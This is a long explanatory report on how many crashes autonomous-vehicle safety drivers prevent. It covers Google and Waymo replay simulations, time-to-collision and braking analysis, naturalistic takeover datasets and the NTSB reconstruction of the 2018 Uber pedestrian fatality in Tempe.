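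A simulated scene can look realistic and still be wrong about what would have happened. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested two publicly available models, Vista and DrivingWorld, on 186 short scenes. Each event in real driving happens only once, so the researchers got the correct answers from a conventional driving simulator, where they could rerun the same scene with a different action by the test car. In a typical scene, a car emerges from a side street, and the model has to predict what the camera would have filmed if the test car had accelerated. The correct video still contains the emerging car.

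When a car's action was changed in simulation, the video models often left out an event that the camera had recorded later, such as another car emerging. On a scale where 1 means that a video matches the true alternative and 0 means that it matches a version in which the event never happened, Vista scored 0.38 and DrivingWorld 0.31. Such models usually receive the video only up to the moment when the action changes, so they have no information about a car that is about to emerge. When Zhang and colleagues carried the later recording over into the new viewpoint and used the models to fill in only the gaps, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67.

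They did not test Waymo's model, and Waymo hasn't explained how much of the later recording its model uses. The 2020 procedure has an advantage here because it keeps the recorded paths of other road users unless they lead to an overlap. If a cyclist ran a red light just after the takeover, they also run it in the replay.

Any replay has to separate what would have happened anyway from what happened because of the takeover. For example, the cyclist who ran the light would have done so anyway, but the merging driver who steered back at the sound of the horn was responding to the takeover. Zhang and colleagues avoided this difficulty by simulating only one second after the change of action, since people need about that long to notice something and respond. Replays of a takeover usually have to run longer, so someone must decide which parts of the recording to keep.

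### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can inspect very little of this because Waymo's reaction models and the recordings they start from are proprietary. Readers can judge the assumption about the wrong-way driver only because Schwall and colleagues stated it along with the speed of impact.

Researchers can run similar simulations on driving software that they can obtain. Zhou (2025), *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, replaces the rear driver with the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo software in scenes based on real rear-end crashes. The car in front follows a predetermined path and never reacts to Apollo. This matters little here because drivers rarely respond to a car behind them, but it would be a poor assumption for a merging car. Zhou also used how close the cars came to colliding to distinguish near-crashes from safe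 outcomes, which isn't possible when the simulation records only whether they touched. The study provides no evidence about Waymo's or Zoox's software, and it contains no takeovers.

The best way to validate a simulator is to run the same scene in simulation and with a real vehicle, then compare the outcomes. Lambertenghi and colleagues call it false confidence when the car passes in simulation but fails in reality, and a false alarm when it fails only in simulation. In a replay, false confidence would lead developers to miss a crash that the safety driver prevented, and a false alarm would lead them to credit the driver with preventing a crash that would not have happened. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend that researchers publish how often each error occurs, including in cases where the car narrowly passes or fails.

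Few studies come near that standard. Of the 235 in the review, 188 released no code, data or other test material. The reviewers sorted measurements of how closely simulation matches reality into four types: what the sensors perceive, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves and how safe the outcome is. Only 61 studies reported measurements of at least two types, and only three covered all four. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared two driving systems in software-only, partly simulated and fully real tests. This is the right kind of comparison, but the experiment used a small-scale vehicle indoors, which is very different from a car travelling at 35 miles per hour in traffic.

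Companies can make such comparisons with real cars on a test track. They could stage the crosswalk scene with a dummy pedestrian, let the car brake without a takeover, and see whether it stops where the simulator predicted. Webb and colleagues wrote that Waymo uses track tests to check its simulator's assumptions. These tests can confirm how the software and brakes behave, but not how an unsuspecting driver behind the car would react, because drivers on a test track expect something to happen.

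Official bodies have begun to set standards for simulations. Guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion about conditions that were not compared. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, also requires physical checks, but its procedure allows a simulated car to perceive its surroundings perfectly. A replay that assumed perfect perception would be useless for a takeover in which the car had failed to see a cyclist. Nobody outside Waymo appears to have validated its published takeover replays.

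A company could test its simulations more cheaply, without a track, by starting replays at thousands of moments when the safety driver did not take over and comparing the simulated seconds with what the car and the people around it really did. Most of those moments would be easy to predict, so the company would have to include plenty of tense ones. It could also check its predictions once the cars run without safety drivers. Favarò and colleagues write that observations after deployment should eventually confirm the predictions a company made beforehand. If replays had been missing many prevented crashes, driverless cars with similar software on similar roads should crash more often than the company predicted.

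## What the published simulations found

Google and its successor Waymo have each published a count of the crashes that safety drivers prevented, according to replay simulations. Google's count covers California from September 2014 to November 2015. Waymo's covers the area around Phoenix, mostly in 2019.

### Google's 13 simulated contacts

During California's first reporting period, Google's cars drove 424,331 autonomous miles on the state's public roads, and Google reported 341 disengagements. In 272 of these, the software detected a failure and handed control to the driver. In the other 69, the driver took over for safety reasons. When Google replayed those 69 in simulation, the car touched something in 13 of them, as Korosec reported in *Humans Saved Google's Self-Driving Cars From 13 Accidents* (2016). The car's own behaviour caused ten of the 13, including two contacts with traffic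 cones, and another driver's recklessness caused three.

Thirteen is 19 percent of the drivers' 69 decisions to take over and 4 percent of the 341 reported disengagements. Neither percentage is the share of all takeovers that prevented a crash, because both leave out the routine takeovers that Google did not have to report. Waymo put those at many thousands a year in its next filing. If Google had 5,000 takeovers of all kinds in this period, 13 would be about a quarter of 1 percent of them.

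The 4 percent figure is also calculated as if none of the 272 detected failures would have ended in a crash, although Google did not report replay results for them. Templeton, in *Google releases detailed intervention rates* (2016), took the filing to mean that failures did not generally lead to simulated contacts, presumably because a backup system would have taken over. That may be right, but if 5 percent of the failures would have ended in a crash, the safety drivers prevented about 27 crashes instead of 13.

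According to Consumer Watchdog's *Google Reports Self-Driving Car Mistakes*, Google said that in each of the 13 cases the simulated car would have made contact that a human driver could reasonably have avoided. Google did not publish its assumptions about the other road users. Those assumptions don't matter for the two contacts with cones, because cones don't move. These two are probably the most certain of the 13 prevented contacts, and the least serious.

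In the other 56 cases, Google calculated that the car would probably not have touched anything. Some of them still involved serious mistakes, such as misperceiving traffic lights or failing to yield to pedestrians. If a car fails to yield when the pedestrian is still far away, the replay ends without contact and the takeover prevented no crash, but the same mistake a few seconds later could have killed someone. These cases don't belong in a count of prevented crashes, but a company can't ignore them when deciding whether to remove the safety driver. Waymo said in its next filing that its simulator could generate thousands of variations on each event, with different timings, speeds and angles. The share of variations that ended in contact would have been more informative than a single yes-or-no result for each takeover, but Waymo did not publish it.

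### How the share changed

Eight of the 13 simulated contacts happened over about 53,000 miles in the last three months of the 2014 reporting, and the other five over about 370,000 miles in 2015. The rate fell from one every 6,600 miles to one every 74,000. If the true rate had stayed the same, the chance of so many contacts happening in the first eighth of the driving would have been less than 1 in 10,000. The software had probably improved, though easier routes could also have lowered the rate. Chris Urmson, who then directed Google's programme, warned that the number could rise again as the cars moved into harder conditions.

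Drivers did not take over less often as the simulated contacts became rarer. Templeton noted that 29 of the 69 safety takeovers came in the last five months. Google found no simulated contacts in the 230,000 miles driven from April to November 2015, a period that includes those five months. The share of safety takeovers that prevented a contact fell from 13 of 40 to 0 of 29. An analyst who applied the earlier share to the last five months would have credited the drivers with preventing nine crashes, none of which appeared in Google's replays.

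Waymo did not say how many simulated contacts there were in its filing for 2016. The total disengagement rate fell by three quarters that year, mostly because there were fewer alarms for detected failures, which fell from 0.64 to 0.07 per thousand miles. Takeovers that drivers chose to make for safety fell only from 0.16 to 0.13 per thousand miles, and all 13 earlier simulated contacts had come from takeovers that drivers chose to make. Without a new count, nobody outside the company could tell whether safety drivers were preventing fewer crashes.

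### Waymo's 47 contacts around Phoenix

Waymo's next count, by Schwall and colleagues, is much more detailed. It covers 6.1 million miles with a trained operator in 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles from January 2019 to September 2020. It includes every contact, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stopped car. Of the 47 contacts, 20 were real and 27 happened only in simulated replays. Thirty were in the lowest severity class, S0, where no injury is expected, and none reached the two highest, S2 and S3.

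More than 99.9 percent of disengagements led to no simulated contact, so the 27 that did were less than 0.1 percent of the total. There must therefore have been more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. In California, where the law defined disengagements more narrowly, Waymo reported one every 13,219 miles for the same year. The first rate is at least 58 times the second, and the difference in definitions probably explains most of the gap.

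For prevented crashes, the rate per mile is more useful because it doesn't depend on what the company calls a disengagement. Waymo's operators prevented about one contact every 226,000 miles, or 4.4 per million miles. Because this rate is based on only 27 events, the true average could be anywhere from about 155,000 to 343,000 miles. If operators in California had prevented contacts at the same rate, about 6 percent of Waymo's reported disengagements there would have prevented one. This is a rough guess because California's streets differ from those in Phoenix, where the simulated contacts occurred. More than half of those contacts were too minor to injure anyone.

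### Why 62 percent should be 57 percent

Two of the 20 real contacts would have been moderately worse without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues classified those two by their simulated outcomes, which changed the totals to 18 real contacts and 29 simulated ones.

That reclassification has caused confusion. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a later Waymo paper, reports that the human prevented 62 percent of the crashes (29 of 47). But two of the 29 were real contacts that the operator only made milder, so operators prevented 27 of 47, or 57 percent. VentureBeat's headline, *Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 18 accidents over 20 months*, undercounts the accidents in the same way, since there were 20 real contacts. It also calls the cars driverless, though all but one of those contacts involved a car with an operator on board.

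The one contact in a driverless car could also be left out, because nobody was there to take over. Leaving it out gives 27 out of 46, or 59 percent. On these figures, operators reduced contacts from about one every 133,000 miles to one every 321,000 miles.

All three percentages are uncertain because the counts are small. With 47 events, chance alone could put the 57 percent figure anywhere between about 43 and 72 percent. That figure is a percentage of contacts, not of takeovers. Fewer than 0.1 percent of takeovers prevented a contact.

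The 27 may also overstate the benefit if some takeovers caused crashes. Waymo called the 2018 motorcycle crash in Mountain View a "manual collision" because the safety driver was already in control. Schwall and colleagues included at least two contacts that followed a takeover, but did not say how soon after a takeover a collision had to happen to count. The 47 might therefore leave out a crash that an operator caused several seconds after taking over.

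### Which crashes the operators prevented

The operators were much better at preventing some kinds of contact than others:

| Type of contact | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Angled (crossing or turning vehicles) | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching the car | 1 | 2 |
| Other vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
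| **Total** | **18** | **29** |

Schwall and colleagues did not identify the two real contacts that they moved to the simulated column, so any of the column's first six numbers could include one or both. Fourteen of the 15 angled contacts were simulated, compared with 2 of the 16 rear-end ones, and that difference is too large for the two moved contacts to explain.

In 15 of the 16 rear-end contacts, another vehicle hit the back of the Waymo. In eight of those, the Waymo was stopped or slowing gradually for traffic or a signal. A safety driver waiting at a red light can do little about a car approaching from behind, even after seeing it, because there may be nowhere to go. One of the eight involved the driverless car, and there is no particular reason to think an operator would have prevented it.

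Operators had a better chance of preventing a crash when the danger was ahead or to the side. In ten of the 14 simulated angled contacts, another driver failed to give way to a Waymo going straight. In the other four, the Waymo was slowing to turn right, with its signal on, when a car tried to pass it on the right. The operator took over each time, but in simulation the software continued the turn and the vehicles collided. These four cases are probably the best evidence in the Phoenix data of humans compensating for a weakness in the software, although the passing drivers were also taking a risk.

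Safety drivers therefore changed the mix of crashes as well as the number. Rear-end contacts made up 78 percent of the real crashes but 34 percent of the real and simulated crashes combined. The combined figure happens to match the share of rear-end collisions among police-reported crashes on similar urban roads. A researcher who had only Waymo's real crashes might have concluded that almost all of the danger came from behind, because safety drivers had been preventing most of the other kinds.

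Operators also prevented a larger share of the more serious contacts. Of the 17 contacts with at least a 10 percent chance of injuring someone, 13 were simulated, compared with slightly over half of the 30 minor contacts. Eight of the 17 were severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and five of those eight were simulated.

The data can't show whether operators prevented any deaths. Zero contacts at S2 or S3 in 6.1 million miles is compatible with a true rate as high as one every 2 million miles. Schwall and colleagues acknowledged that they had too few miles to draw conclusions about severe crashes.

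### A wrong-way driver and a left turn

In the simulated head-on collision, which happens at night, the software stops the Waymo and a wrong-way driver then hits it. In the real encounter, the operator took over while the other vehicle was still approaching.

Whether this crash would have happened without the human's takeover depends almost entirely on the other driver. The software would not have prevented it, because it kept the car in the lane. The timing hardly matters, since an oncoming vehicle that stays in that lane will reach the stationary car sooner or later. If Waymo was right that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react, the probability of a crash without the takeover, p, was close to 1. If one in four such drivers would have swerved at the last moment, p was 0.75.

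The recording is of limited help in judging whether the other driver would have swerved, because that driver kept going while the operator responded. If the operator steered out of the way, the other driver no longer needed to swerve. Still, a person who drives in the wrong lane toward headlights has already missed an obvious warning, so it is reasonable to count this as a crash that the operator prevented.

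The most severe of the 47 contacts was a simulated collision with a vehicle turning left across the Waymo's path at an intersection with traffic lights. The turning driver should have given way. The software started to brake just before the Waymo entered the intersection and slowed the car by 12 miles per hour before impact. Schwall and colleagues placed the severity close to the boundary between S1 and S2.

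A small difference in timing could have been enough for the human to succeed where the software failed. Waymo did not publish the car's speed, but suppose it was travelling at 40 miles per hour and could brake at 7.5 metres per second squared. It would cover about 11 metres while slowing to 28 miles per hour, and about 21 metres while slowing to a complete stop. Braking 0.6 seconds earlier would therefore have let it stop before the point of impact. An attentive operator who suspected that the other car was about to turn could plausibly have braked that much earlier.

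However, the turning driver could also have prevented the crash by acting slightly differently. At 15 miles per hour, a car 4.5 metres long takes about a second to cross the path of a car 2 metres wide. If the driver had hurried, or had stopped before reaching the Waymo's lane, the cars might have missed each other. A driver who had misjudged the gap might have done either, but one who never saw the Waymo would probably have carried on.

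Schwall and colleagues did not state how they assumed this driver would respond. If a third of drivers in that position would have avoided the collision, p was about 0.67. The operator probably prevented a crash here too, but the evidence that it would otherwise have happened is weaker than in the wrong-way case.

### Fault and prevention

In nearly all of the 47 events, another road user broke a traffic rule or made another mistake. In the three real contacts severe enough to deploy airbags, one driver ran a red light at 36 miles per hour, another was driving at 57 in a 35 mph zone, and a third ran into the back of the driverless Waymo. Schwall and colleagues concluded that significant numbers of collisions caused by human drivers' errors would be "simply unavoidable" while automated cars share the road with human drivers. However, Waymo's operators avoided 27 of these contacts.

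A safety driver's takeover can prevent a crash even when the autonomous car is not at fault. The wrong-way driver was entirely to blame, and the Waymo's software responded sensibly, but without the operator there would probably have been a crash. A company that left out such cases because its car had done nothing wrong would underestimate how many crashes would follow from removing the safety driver.

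The software may have a weakness even when another driver makes a mistake. In one simulated rear-end contact, the Waymo braked almost to a stop while turning left in an intersection, and the vehicle behind hit it at 16 miles per hour. The following driver was going too fast and too close, but the Waymo's braking set off the collision. In all three contacts with pedestrians or cyclists, the Waymo had just stopped in a way the other person may not have expected.

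This makes it hard to compare Waymo's results with Google's. Google attributed ten of its 13 simulated contacts to its own car, while nearly all of Waymo's Phoenix events involved another person's error. The software had probably become much better by then. But Google identified a cause for each contact, whereas Waymo listed any error by another road user that contributed. Waymo counted the four cars that passed on the right as other drivers' mistakes, though an analyst looking for a main cause might well have blamed the Waymo for at least some of those events.

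The 27 prevented contacts also don't show that an ordinary driver would have done better than the software. Waymo chose operators with good driving records and trained them in defensive driving, and they could give their full attention to spotting danger. Schwall and colleagues expected them to avoid collisions better than people driving normally.

### What developers have published since

Schwall and colleagues hoped that their paper's main long-term contribution would be "the example set" by sharing such data. From 2021 to 2026, no developer, including Waymo, appears to have published a comparable count. Waymo's main safety publications now focus on driverless cars, which have no safety-driver takeovers to replay. But the company still drove more than 3.3 million test miles in California in 2025, mostly or entirely with safety drivers, so it has had plenty of new takeovers to simulate.

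Other companies have published different measures. In its safety case framework, Zoox (2026) combines simulation with real driving to predict how often its robotaxi will be in a collision, injure someone or kill someone. The predictions are for a car with nobody to take over, so they don't show how many crashes Zoox's safety drivers prevented during testing. According to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), Zoox relied more on simulation and analysis than on supervised miles because its robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals. But it reported 20 disengagements from test driving in California in 2025 and could have published replays of those.

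Aurora's *4Q24 Shareholder Letter* uses an "Autonomy Performance Indicator" that falls when one of its self-driving trucks needs support on site. This is useful to investors because such support is expensive. But the score can fall when a truck stops safely with a flat tyre, and it would not fall after a near-collision that needed no support.

There are innocent reasons for withholding counts of simulated crashes. The counts depend on assumptions that are hard to explain, and Google's openness in 2016 led to a headline about 13 accidents. The lack of figures is not evidence that the results were bad. But companies choose when to publish, and the two published counts may come from periods when the results were relatively good. When Google released its first figures, critics quoted by Consumer Watchdog called for it to release the video and technical data from each disengagement too.

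Without newer figures, anyone who wants to estimate prevented crashes from a recent filing has to borrow an old rate. For 2025, the figures from Consumer Watchdog imply about 174 disengagements at Waymo. The number of crashes that Waymo's safety drivers prevented then depends on which result the reader borrows:

| Borrowed result | Prevented crashes, Waymo in California, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google, 19% of safety takeovers | 33 |
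| Google, 4% of all reported disengagements | 7 |
| Phoenix, under 0.1% of all switch-offs | Under 0.2 |
| Phoenix, one every 226,000 miles | 15 |

The estimate of under 0.2 is clearly wrong because it applies a share of all disengagements to the much smaller number that were reported. The estimate of 33 assumes that drivers started every disengagement. The estimate of 15 is probably the most defensible of the four because it is based only on miles driven, but it assumes that safety drivers prevented crashes at the same rate per mile with Waymo's 2025 software in California as with its 2019 software around Phoenix.

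## What second-by-second recordings of takeovers show

An instrumented car can record its speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead, the driver's pedal use and whether the automation is on, up to a hundred times a second. Researchers can use these recordings to calculate how hard the car had to brake when the human took over and to see whether the system had already started braking. They could do neither with California's one-line entries. Because developers don't publish most of their own recordings, much of the public evidence comes from related settings, such as privately owned cars with driver assistance.

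### Time-to-collision

Time-to-collision is how long a car would take to hit the object ahead if neither changed speed. It equals the gap between them divided by the closing speed. If a car is 20 metres behind another and gaining on it at 10 metres per second, the time-to-collision is 2 seconds.

Two seconds sounds like an emergency, but the car needs only moderate braking to avoid contact. If the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed, the braking that just avoids it is

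required braking = closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap)

In the example that is 100 ÷ 40, or 2.5 metres per second squared, half the level that California's new rules count as hard braking. An automated system can brake that hard too. A short time-to-collision therefore doesn't prove that only the human could have prevented a crash, because the system might have started braking a moment later. The longer it waited, the harder it would have had to brake:

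| Braking starts after | Gap left | Required braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 20 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 0.5 seconds | 15 m | 3.3 m/s² |
| 1 second | 10 m | 5 m/s² |
| 1.5 seconds | 5 m | 10 m/s² |

If the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the system has about 1.4 seconds to react. The takeover prevented a crash only if the system would have waited longer than that to brake and the car ahead would not have sped up or moved away.

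Required braking is a better test of danger than time-to-collision, because two cars that are both 2 seconds from a collision can be in very different danger. A car creeping up on a traffic queue at 2 metres per second needs to brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared, while a car approaching a stopped lorry at 25 metres per second needs to brake at 6.25. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, defines an imminent collision risk as one that braking at less than 5 metres per second squared can't avoid. The car in the example reaches that point after one second without braking.

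Response timing matters for human drivers too. In a driving-simulator study, Louw and colleagues (2017) found that drivers were more likely to crash if they began to avoid the obstacle late relative to how fast they were closing on it. Drivers who took a long time to resume control were not more likely to crash. In the collisions, drivers began to act when the time-to-collision was already below about 3.3 seconds.

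### Takeovers in cars with driver assistance

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) analyses 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. Its public dataset, ADAS-TO, covers cars with Level 2 assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises and remains responsible. Each recording runs from ten seconds before the system disengaged to ten seconds after, and combines video of the road with data from the car. The carmaker's own system was in use in about two-thirds of the recordings, and openpilot, an open-source assistance program, was in use in the rest.

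Most of the takeovers had an ordinary explanation. Drivers were turning in 4,192 cases, stopping for a traffic light or sign in 3,090 and changing lanes in 2,581, together 60 percent of the total. After removing these and some unclear cases, Wang and Zhou were left with 6,206 takeovers in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. The sorting involved some judgement. When team members relabelled 325 recordings without seeing the original labels, the two sets of labels matched 79 percent of the time.

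In 65.6 percent of the remaining takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers began to act before the system disengaged. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, probably because pressing the brake usually switches the system off. When that happens, the recorded disengagement results from the driver's decision, and researchers have to look at the seconds before it to learn what prompted that decision.

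### Why the margin usually shrank after the takeover

In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 percent of them, the lowest time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. A successful takeover can produce this pattern, as can one that came too late or made things worse.

If the driver in the 20-metre example brakes immediately at 3 metres per second squared, the gap stops shrinking at about 3 metres. Time-to-collision still falls from 2 seconds to about 1.5 before it rises, because the gap at first shrinks proportionally faster than the closing speed. By Wang and Zhou's formula, time-to-collision starts to rise only when braking exceeds the closing speed squared divided by the gap. This threshold is always twice the minimum braking needed to avoid contact, and here it is 5 metres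 per second squared.

In takeovers with braking, the average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Wang and Zhou estimated that in about three-quarters of the cases where the car was closing on the vehicle ahead, it stopped closing or returned to its earlier time-to-collision within five seconds. The estimate is uncertain because tracking of the vehicle ahead was lost in 772 of the 2,031 cases.

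### How many were close calls

Time-to-collision fell below 2 seconds in 142 (3.9 percent) of the 3,662 takeovers with valid data for the five seconds after disengagement. This percentage doesn't measure how many takeovers prevented a crash. It leaves out takeovers in which the driver braked early enough to keep time-to-collision from falling that low, even if the system would have hit the car ahead. It can also include takeovers in which the driver caused the low time-to-collision by accelerating after taking over.

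Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 takeovers that they called safety-critical, 13 percent of the 5,781 they had screened. A takeover could qualify without being a near-crash, because it only had to meet one of nine criteria, and four of these select roughly the most extreme 2 percent of the data by design. One of the four is how fast the driver turned the steering wheel. If every driver had turned it half as fast, the threshold would have halved too, and the criterion would still have selected the same 116 takeovers. The criterion that selected the most, 253, was distance from the centre of the lane, which can be large on an empty road.

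*ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the first paper on the dataset, used a different test on an earlier version with 15,659 takeovers. It counted a takeover as critical if the time-to-collision was under 3 seconds or the headway was under 0.8 seconds. Headway is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed, so it can be short even when the gap isn't shrinking. Of the 285 critical takeovers, 112 qualified on headway alone. In the 5,543 cases where the car was closing on another vehicle, the median time-to-collision was 14.9 seconds, and Wang and colleagues concluded that most takeovers were preemptive.

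Two researchers later watched all 285 recordings for *Observe Before You Alert* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026). The team removed 64 because the driver had taken over mainly for reasons other than safety, such as comfort or roadworks. Watching the video therefore ruled out more than a fifth of the takeovers that had looked critical in the measurements.

| Test for a critical takeover | Takeovers that met it |
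|---|---|
| Time-to-collision under 3 seconds or headway under 0.8 | 285 of 15,659 |
| The same, with safety as the main reason on video | 221 of 15,659 |
| Time-to-collision under 2 seconds after the takeover | 142 of 3,662 |
| Any of nine criteria | 749 of 5,781 |

Even video can only suggest why a driver acted. For *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) asked 17 Porsche employees to record a spoken explanation each time they intervened while commuting with a system that controlled only the car's speed. The drivers intervened 3,335 times in 4,334 kilometres, or about once every 1.3 kilometres. The most common reason was personal preference, such as wanting to take a bend faster. The same method would work for safety drivers, who could say straight after a takeover whether they had expected a crash, though they might be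 wrong.

### What the assistance system would have done

The best candidates for prevented crashes in ADAS-TO are the 323 reviewed cases in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In one of them, the carmaker's system barely slowed the car for most of the approach and began to brake late, and then the driver braked sharply. The system had started to respond, so it might have avoided a crash by itself, but the recording doesn't show whether it would have because the driver's braking replaced the system's.

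In 97 of the 323 cases, the video showed a vehicle ahead that was missing from the recorded sensor data, appeared in it late or didn't match it. A system that hasn't detected a car won't brake for it, so some of these takeovers may well have prevented a crash. But Wang and Zhou didn't have the carmakers' internal data, so they couldn't tell whether the systems themselves had missed the vehicle.

Drivers braked at more than 5 metres per second squared in 17 percent of the rapid-closing cases. The UN definition uses the same level, but the share of cases that met the definition may not be 17 percent. Across the dataset, drivers generally braked harder than the gap and closing speed required.

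Wang and Zhou also compared takeovers with 1,268 episodes from the same drives in which the car was closing on another vehicle and the driver left the system on. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing faster than a model of human braking predicted. A system that brakes later than drivers would makes them uneasy, which helps explain why they intervene, but this doesn't show that the system would have braked too late. The episodes without a takeover show what the system does by itself, though drivers presumably left it on because those situations looked safe.

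The dataset is also limited as evidence about safety drivers. Most of the people in it are private owners, many of them enthusiasts who volunteered their recordings, and they were supervising systems that carmakers design to depend on a driver. A trained safety driver in a self-driving test car may step in earlier, and the car's software may need less help, so the 3.9 percent figure shouldn't be applied to a company's disengagements. The data recorded after a takeover also reflect what the human did, so, as Wang and Zhou acknowledge, they can't establish what would have happened had the system stayed on.

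### Safety drivers watching remote drivers

In *Learning from Disengagements*, Hans and Adamy (2025) studied trained safety drivers in cars that were driven remotely by people. The remote drivers work for the company Vay and steer a car on public roads from a control station using live video. While 25 of them gained experience in Las Vegas, a safety driver sat in the car and intervened 183 times in 14,292 kilometres, or about once every 78 kilometres.

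The researchers used video to sort the interventions by the remote driver's mistake:

| Mistake | Share of interventions |
|---|---|
| Reacted too late to another road user or an obstacle | 37.7% |
| Left the lane | 22.4% |
| Braked too late for a sign or signal | 19.1% |
| Misjudged a light that was turning red | 7.7% |
| Other | 13.1% |

Hans and Adamy excluded interventions due to technical failures or other people's bad driving, so every case they counted involved a mistake by the remote driver. The categories don't show how dangerous each mistake was, and Hans and Adamy write that they can't say whether the interventions were necessary.

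About 61 percent of the late reactions to road users and obstacles happened below 6 miles per hour. At those speeds, a car braking at 5 metres per second squared stops in less than a metre, so a remote driver who reacted slightly later might still have avoided a parked car. But two-thirds of the late reactions were at junctions, where a slow car can pull out in front of a fast one.

Remote drivers also announced what they saw and intended to do, which gives some evidence about whether they would have corrected themselves. Beginners with less than 200 kilometres of experience accounted for 27 of the 35 interventions for late braking at signs and signals. In 25 of those 27, the beginner had already called out the sign or light but braked inadequately. In the other two, the beginner did not react at all, so the safety driver was probably more necessary. With an automated system, the software's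 planned path could provide similar evidence if the company released it.

### Sorting a robotaxi fleet's takeovers by computer

In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) from Tsinghua University, the ride-hailing company Didi and elsewhere tried to sort takeovers automatically. They drew on 2,843 disengagements from self-driving cars in Beijing and Guangzhou. They wanted to train the driving policy, the software that chooses the car's actions, on its real failures and leave out takeovers that drivers had made casually.

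The method looks for unusual behaviour by other road users. A model trained on the policy's past experience generates 1,000 positions that a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle might plausibly reach one second later. If the real position has a probability below 0.01 percent, the method classifies the movement as unusual. It searches back from the takeover for the first unusual movement and treats that as the point when the reason for the takeover began. In one case, the model predicted that a pedestrian would give way, but the pedestrian sped up. If nobody nearby did anything unusual, the method classifies the takeover as casual.

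The method correctly found no reason for a takeover in 2,221 of 2,400 test frames (92.5 percent), but these frames showed normal driving, which the researchers assumed to be equivalent to casual takeovers. In a second test, a simulated driver stopped for rubbish on the road that the car's perception system had missed. The method correctly found no fault in the driving policy in 568 of 600 frames (94.7 percent). Zhou and colleagues did not report how many of the 2,843 real disengagements were casual, or how often the method's findings matched the safety drivers' reasons.

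A takeover with no identifiable reason can still have prevented a crash. If the car pulls out in front of a cyclist who is riding normally, the method would classify the takeover as casual. If the perception system misses rubbish in the road, the car may hit it even though the driving policy has not failed. A takeover can also have an identifiable reason without preventing a crash, as when a pedestrian behaves unexpectedly but the car has plenty of room to stop. The method is therefore more useful for choosing training examples than for counting prevented crashes.

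## Crash records with a safety driver aboard and without one

A takeover that comes too late and one that prevents a crash each count as one disengagement. If the safety driver never reacts, there may be no disengagement to count. Crash records include some of these failures. They also cover cars without a safety driver, so they can include crashes that one would have prevented.

### The Tempe crash

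On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing away from any crosswalk, on a dry road with working street lights. A safety driver sat behind the wheel, and the automated system had been driving for 19 minutes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data and cameras. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

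| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 mph | The safety driver looks down |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The system switches between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The system classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | It sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it |
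| 1.2 | 43 mph | It recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 1 | 43 mph | The safety driver looks up |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The system sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The safety driver steers left, which disengages the system |

The sensors worked, and the system tracked the woman until the crash. But whenever it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it treated her as either stationary or travelling along the next lane. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crosswalks.

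Uber added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. After recognising an emergency, the system waited while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took control. It did not alert the driver during that second. Afterwards it would brake hard only if braking within its limits could still avoid the collision. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, without trying to make the impact less severe. Uber therefore relied on the driver in the emergencies that left a person the least time to react.

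The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact.

A rough calculation supports this. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 metres per second squared, so it needed about 21 metres to stop from 43 mph. It was about 22 metres from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before the crash. To stop in time, a driver who took one second to react therefore had to notice the danger 2.2 seconds before impact. By then, the woman had been in the driver's line of sight for more than three seconds. When the driver looked up, it was too late to stop the car before impact, even by braking instantly.

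### The protections that Uber had removed

The car was a Volvo with a factory-fitted system that warns of collisions and brakes for pedestrians. Uber and Volvo had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's automated driving was engaged. They thought the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active, using 20 variations of the woman's speed and direction. In 17 of them, the car avoided her without having to stop, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The NTSB notes that the simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in a good result, so the real system might have done worse.

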